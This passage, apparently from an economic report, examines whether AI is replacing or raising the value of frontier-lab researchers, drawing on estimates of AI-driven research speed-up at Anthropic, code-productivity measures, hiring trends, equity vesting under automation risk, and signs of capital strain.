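| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1, so one change in how they calculated prices turned substitutes into weak complements. The second model has a worse problem because they had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. Neither result is strong enough to support a pay forecast.

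Another approach infers the importance of labour from what research organisations spend on it. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) does this with US industry statistics and gives labour a weight of 0.80 and compute 0.20. The same reasoning would give labour a weight of about 0.15 at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, when pay was 15% of its combined spending on pay and compute. The method also assumes that σ is exactly 1, so it can't show whether compute replaces labour. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials, which could measure this directly.

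### How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

The best evidence on what AI now does inside a lab is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

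The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the reasoning behind the 80%, or METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop further acceleration over the next year.

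*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the 80%. A lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and Tadepalli calculates that counting this extra compute cuts AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress would take about 3.5 times the labour if compute for experiments stayed the same, but only twice the labour if that compute also doubled. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, but Tadepalli's objection is about compute for experiments.

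Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates a much larger effect on labour in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models also improve because labs train them with more compute, so to double overall progress, researchers would have to find better methods two to three times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally in finding those methods, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, which is four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she thinks labour would have to increase perhaps tenfold today. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

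To decide what to offer a researcher, a lab needs to know how much progress it would lose if she left and the AI stayed. Even a tenfold increase in what people and AI achieve together doesn't show whether she has become more valuable.

### What AI-written code shows

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, but the share of code it writes is a poor measure of how much of a researcher's job it does. In October 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code of little value.

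METR (2026) considered similar doubts in a July note about Anthropic, where each researcher was producing about eight times as much code as before. AI may use more than twice as many lines for the same job, and some of what it writes is code nobody would have bothered to write before. If half of the code is just extra lines, the real increase is fourfold. If three-quarters of the remaining code is worth only a tenth as much as normal code, each researcher's output is worth just 1.3 times what it was. METR still thought Anthropic's own statements were consistent with researchers being more than twice as productive.

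In a May survey, also by METR (2026), respondents said AI tools made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable at the median, depending on the question. They expected their work to be 2.5 times as valuable with AI tools by March 2027.

People also still do some work better than AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Epoch AI's staff study the AI industry and do not train frontier models, so the result may not apply to frontier labs. Still, it suggests that people can remain necessary even when AI writes most of the code.

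### Labs are still hiring, mostly experienced people

Anthropic more than doubled its research staff in a year, which it would have had little reason to do if AI were already a close substitute for researchers. Most of the team is new to the company, but 宁 reports, again from People in AI's data, that its members average 12 to 16 years of work experience. Anthropic is therefore paying mainly for experience gained elsewhere.

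This fits the idea that AI takes over junior tasks first and makes experienced people more valuable. But People in AI gives no earlier average to compare with, and Anthropic may always have preferred experienced staff. Its compute also grew very quickly, which would have increased its demand for researchers even without better AI. Meta kept hiring researchers too, though about as many left.

If labs do hire fewer beginners, pay for experienced researchers could rise further for a few years. Fewer people would learn to manage a large training run, so that skill would become scarcer unless AI learned it first.

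### Researchers who expect their advantage to end

Axios reports that some researchers already think their skills will command such high pay for only a short time. They worry that AI will eventually automate more of the work of improving models and weaken their bargaining power. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that even clients with a lot of equity often ask what would happen if their good fortune changed.

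Such fears make early pay more attractive. Suppose a researcher can have $3 million a year for four years, or $6 million in the first year and $1 million in each of the next three. The steady offer pays $12 million in total and the early one $9 million. But if she thinks there is a 40% chance at the end of each year that the lab will stop needing her and she will lose the rest, the steady offer is worth about $6.5 million on average and the early one $7.2 million. She also has more reason to change jobs now than to wait two years for a better offer.

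Forecasts suggest that AI research could be automated before the usual four-year grant fully vests. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that its AI would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could almost fully automate it by the end of that year. By then, little more than a quarter of a grant made in December 2026 would have vested. A short delay in any hard part of the work would make this single extrapolation wrong, but a researcher could ask for faster vesting without fully believing it.

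Shares may protect a researcher against automation better than cash does. If AI replaces her and makes the lab more profitable, her vested shares rise in value as her pay falls. But shares would not protect her in an investment crash, when their price and her outside offers would fall together. A researcher who fears both has reason to want shares that vest early and to sell some of them.

Labs may instead be paying a lot now because they expect AI to take over the research soon. Cotra argues that if faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, progress could compound extremely quickly. A lab that believes this would pay the most for people who could give it a lead before AI took over. Pay could therefore be very high today and still fall sharply soon afterwards.

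### What would happen if the money ran out

The labs' ability to pay also depends on investors and on the large technology companies that finance much of the industry's compute. 宁 points to signs of strain. Amazon's capital spending for 2026 was about to exceed its operating cash flow, and American technology companies had issued about 70% more debt than the year before. In China, Tencent's quarterly free cash flow turned negative for the first time in years, although the company says it would have been positive without advance payments for compute. Alibaba's was negative $6.57 billion.

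This doesn't mean a crash is coming. Borrowing to build data centres is sensible if customers will pay to use them, but it makes companies depend on lenders as well as customers, and lenders can change their minds within weeks. 宁 expects pay to adjust faster if, in the same quarter, growth in capital spending turns negative, free cash flow stays negative, technology companies borrow less and lenders demand higher interest.

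Small start-ups would probably have to cut their offers first. Anthropic has enough cash to keep paying salaries for years, but its staff would lose much of their equity's value straight away.

Falling pay would look similar at first whichever cause was responsible. Other changes at the labs would help to tell them apart.

| What to watch | If AI is replacing researchers | If capital is running short |
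|---|---|---|
| Compute used for research | Keeps growing | Stops growing or falls |
| Pace of model improvement | Stays high as research hiring slows | Slows |
| Labs' share prices | Hold up or rise | Fall |
| Whose pay falls first | People whose tasks AI has learned, even at rich labs | People at labs with little cash, whatever their skills |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their compute. If several labs did so every quarter, outsiders could check the first row of the table and compare it with hiring. The clearest sign that AI was replacing researchers would be a well-funded lab with growing compute letting experienced researchers leave without trying to match offers from other employers.

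The causes could also overlap. A lab that runs short of money has a strong reason to find out how much work AI can do without people, and if it lays off researchers, it may not rehire them when investors return.
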